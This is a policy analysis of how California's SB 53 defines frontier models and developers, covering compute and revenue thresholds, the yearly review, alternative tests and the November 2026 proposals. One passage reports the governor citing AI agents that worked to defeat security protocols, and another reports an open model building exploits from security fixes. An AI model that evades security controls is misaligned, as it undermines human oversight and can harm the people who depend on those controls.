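Training compute also becomes a weaker measure when models improve after their initial training. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. They still advised regulators to count only the initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute used. That advice looks dated, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second International AI Safety Report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though larger initial runs still help. SB 53 counts compute from the developer's own later training as well as the initial run.

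Neither bill counts the computation that a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough of this computation could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A model as old as GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase, but some systems have kept improving over a 10,000-fold one. Adding this computation to the training total would hardly help, because each answer uses so little. A trillion-parameter model that writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 2×10^18 operations, one fifty-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A threshold that accounted for the effect would have to depend on how each user runs the model, which nobody knows when training begins.

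Long reasoning is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price per token at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. The cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500 and about threefold a year on AIME 2024, another mathematics benchmark. These are prices for running models, so they don't show that training has become cheaper at the same rate. But they mean that a user with a fixed budget can get more each year out of a model below the threshold.

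Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long the largest developers keep their lead. The leading open-weight models for which Epoch AI has estimates, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, took about 4 to 6×10^24 operations to train. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones on average. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The figure from private tests is probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

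AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the frontier in cyberattack capability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. Both can be right, because several months is a large gap at the current pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3. That model turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

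Even models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI. Training such a model would almost certainly take fewer than 10^26 operations. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach that number, 28 times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

Lowering the threshold enough to include these models would bring in many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations and 165 will exceed 10^25, the EU's threshold. Adopting the EU's threshold would therefore roughly double the number of models above it, and Kimi K2.5 would still be below.

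## SB 53's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, the Department must then report to the Legislature on whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions, and the thresholds they contain, change only if both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it.

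The Department belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the bill's compute thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the Department's usual work as approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their training compute, and it gives the Department no power to demand the figures.

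Reports of safety incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services, and whistleblowers' reports can go to the Attorney General. Both offices must produce anonymized summaries starting January 1, 2027. The Department's first review is due the same day, so the Department may not have the summaries in time. The two offices may also share individual reports with "appropriate state agencies", which could include the Department.

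### What each definition should cover

Under the section, "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

None of these aims mentions danger. SB 1047's agency would have had to cover models that posed a significant risk, however old they were. Under SB 53's aims, a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 should no longer be covered once it falls far enough behind newer models, even if it could still help someone make a weapon.

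The California Legislature knew that this left a gap. It found in SB 53 that the law should track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Department could describe such models in its report, because it must assess all evidence relevant to the act's purposes. But it would struggle to justify a definition of "frontier model" that covered them.

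SB 53 doesn't define the frontier, so whether there is reason to raise or lower the 10^26-operation threshold depends on how the Department measures it. Epoch AI put Grok 4, the largest training run in July 2025, at 5×10^26 operations. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since then, it would be about 5×10^27 by the end of 2026, or fifty times the threshold, which supports raising it. But if the Department measures the frontier by capability, GPT-5 was there in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6×10^25 operations, so there is a case for a lower threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), presents the review as an answer to "scope creep", meaning that a fixed number covers more developers as computing power grows. That reading favors a higher threshold.

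The current definition of "frontier developer" has no end date. A company that trained one model above 10^26 operations in 2025 and then left the business would still be covered, because it "has trained" a frontier model. To cover only developers at the frontier, the Department could recommend a time limit, such as three years since the last frontier model. SB 53's whistleblower protections use the same definition, so employees of a company that had left the business would also lose those protections once the limit passed.

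Revenue is a weak measure of whether a developer is well resourced. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It still falls in the lower tier because its revenue is below $500 million. An affiliate's revenue counts only if one company controls the other or both have the same owner, so a rich minority investor's revenue would not count. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so if the start-up earned $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

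The definitions that the Department reviews each year do not include "foundation model". A specialized biology model trained on a narrow set of data isn't a foundation model, so SB 53 doesn't cover it, however much computation its training took, and the Department's instructions don't include changing that.

### Five matters to weigh

The Department must take five matters into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations
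- input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government entities and other stakeholders
- whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that they will be a frontier developer or a large one
- how complex it is to determine who and what the law covers
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

SB 53 sets no procedure for collecting stakeholders' views. SB 1047's agency would have had to allow comment periods because it would have issued regulations, but the Department only makes recommendations, so it can decide whom to consult and how.

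The current definitions do fairly well on advance notice and simplicity. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, controls any later training that would add to it, and knows its revenue for the previous year. Verification is much harder because private companies generally don't have to publish their revenue or training compute, so outsiders may be unable to check either.

### From regulation to recommendation

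The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update by regulation the definition of "large developer", the bill's term at the time for the companies it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this power would keep the bill "responsive to technological advancements". Wiener gave the same reason in a statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis, and added that Newsom's working group had recommended making the scope adjustable.

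In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also amended the definition, which had relied on compute, to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. It wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Since the definition now contained both numbers, the Attorney General could apparently have changed either. That would have been a broader power than SB 1047 gave its agency, which could not change the dollar amounts.

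By September, the Legislature had replaced the Attorney General's power with the Department's yearly report. It had also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. In its September 11 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. The committee described the purpose of the Department's report in the same words it had used for the Attorney General's power, although the report does not itself change the definitions.

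A recommendation also takes time to become law. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and taking effect sooner generally requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. If the Department recommended a new threshold on January 1, 2027, and the Legislature passed it that year, it would normally apply from January 1, 2028. At the recent growth rate, the largest training run would be five times bigger by then. A popular bill can get a two-thirds vote, though. The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0.

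### Four possible changes

The table judges four possible changes by advance notice, simplicity and verifiability. The figures are illustrative.

| Possible change | Can a developer tell in advance? | Is it simple to apply? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the compute threshold to 10^27 operations | Yes | Yes | Only roughly, unless developers publish their compute |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest training run | Only if the state publishes the number | No, because it depends on another company's model | Poorly, because outsiders must estimate two models' compute |
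| Cover developers that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Mostly, from the company's budget | Moderately, once the law defines which spending counts | Partly, from audited accounts where these exist |
| Cover models that pass a test of dangerous capabilities | Not before training, but often before release | No, because tests and testing methods vary | Yes for released models, but rarely for internal ones |

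A higher threshold would be easy to draft, but the Department would first need to know how much compute is used to train current frontier models. If the leading developers were training their models with 5×10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^27 would exclude the companies that SB 53 is meant to cover. Few training compute figures are published, so the Department could make that mistake without noticing.

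A relative threshold would keep up with growing training runs without repeated amendments, but it would be only as accurate as the estimate of the largest run. A tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute is 5×10^25 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimates could be off by a factor of 30 either way, so the true threshold could be anywhere from 1.7×10^24 to 1.5×10^27. The threshold could also change while a developer was training a model.

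The state could solve both problems by publishing one official number each January. To allow this, the Legislature would have to let an agency set the number under a formula, which would restore part of the power the Legislature took away in 2025.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of deciding coverage model by model. They suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Many of the relevant risks depend on how a company behaves across all its work, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally. A spending test would also cover a company that divided a large budget among many models, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

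A spending test would fit easily into SB 53 because the law already places its duties on developers. The test could replace the compute threshold, but it seems more useful as an alternative to the revenue threshold, so that the start-up that earns $50 million and spends $1.5 billion would count as a large frontier developer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that the current thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company with $501 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and faces civil penalties, while one with $499 million is exempt from both. A spending test would not remove the cliff, but it would stop companies from avoiding the stricter duties just by keeping their revenue low.

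It would be difficult to decide which spending counts. A carmaker that develops its own AI would have to separate that work from the rest of its research. The law would also have to say whether to count salaries, failed experiments and the cost of chips the company owns. Anjney Midha raised similar questions about SB 1047's cost floor, and they would matter more here because SB 1047 counted only computing power.

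A capability test is the only one of the four that would directly cover a dangerous model that cost little to train. Such tests exist, because large frontier developers already have to define capability thresholds in their published frameworks, but each company chooses its own. The state would have to choose one set of tests, say how much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities, and decide which developers must test. If only developers that already suspected a danger had to test, a company could stay outside the law by not checking its models for dangerous capabilities.

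Thresholds based on what goes into a model are simpler and give more advance notice, because a company knows its computing power and budget before it knows what the model can do. The Department only has to consider simplicity and advance notice, so it could still recommend a capability test. But a spending test for large frontier developers, with the 10^26 threshold left in place, seems easier to justify. It fits the aim of covering well-resourced developers, and every company the law already covers would stay covered, though some would move up to the stricter duties.

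### Thresholds in other laws

In its yearly review, the Department must consider international standards and federal guidance, but it "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes. For example, if Congress chose 10^27 operations, the Department would have to recommend the same number unless it concluded that doing so would leave out models at the frontier.

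There is no such federal definition yet, because Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of December 4, 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed, California could keep a broader definition, but its Department of Technology would have to explain why SB 53's purposes required it.

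*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that American bills often use a high compute threshold inspired by Executive Order 14110. The Department can therefore learn only a limited amount from comparing American thresholds, because agreement among laws is weak evidence for a number if they all took it from the same source.

The EU can change its threshold more quickly than California can. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has two powers that California's Department of Technology lacks. It can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

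The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Amending SB 53 would not change New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, so a company could become a large frontier developer in California while its status in those states stayed the same.

### The first review and the November 2026 proposals

As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* and listed the first report as due on January 1, 2027. The Department's page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what the Department must consider.

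The definitions still had not changed by August, when the National Law Review gave the thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million. Newsom signed two more AI laws in September, but both deal with auditors. Moses says SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organizations that can audit AI developers, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

*Trust but Verify*, published on November 10, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy by having developers disclose their practices and letting the government check them. The definitions therefore also affect what the state can learn. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and it places no reporting duty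 on other developers. If the definitions were too narrow, the state might never hear about the incidents that would show this.

The Department's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency, pushed more directly to change the definitions. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons. The order led to the agency's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on November 18. The agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

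The governor's office summarized its proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

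The summary says that "all AI companies" would have to follow the minimum standards. Taken literally, that would include start-ups far below both of SB 53's thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the law's aim of sparing smaller companies. The reactions that Newsom's office collected in *What they are saying* (2026) also suggest a narrower change. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, agreed with the report that heavy investment in AI research and development should qualify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, praised the report for proposing to fix the scope of existing state laws.

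This is the spending test, used as an alternative to revenue. The Department isn't bound by its parent agency's view, but it would need a good reason to recommend keeping revenue as the only test six weeks after the agency proposed otherwise.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of this will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. The day after the agency published its report, Becerra said he would work with the Legislature from January to carry out its recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). In a statement that the Governor of California also published, Becerra listed what he wanted to put into law: safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. The statement does not mention the definitions, though Becerra promised to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to". Any bill that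 builds new duties on SB 53 will have to specify which companies they apply to, so the Legislature may consider the definitions in early 2027 whatever the Department recommends.
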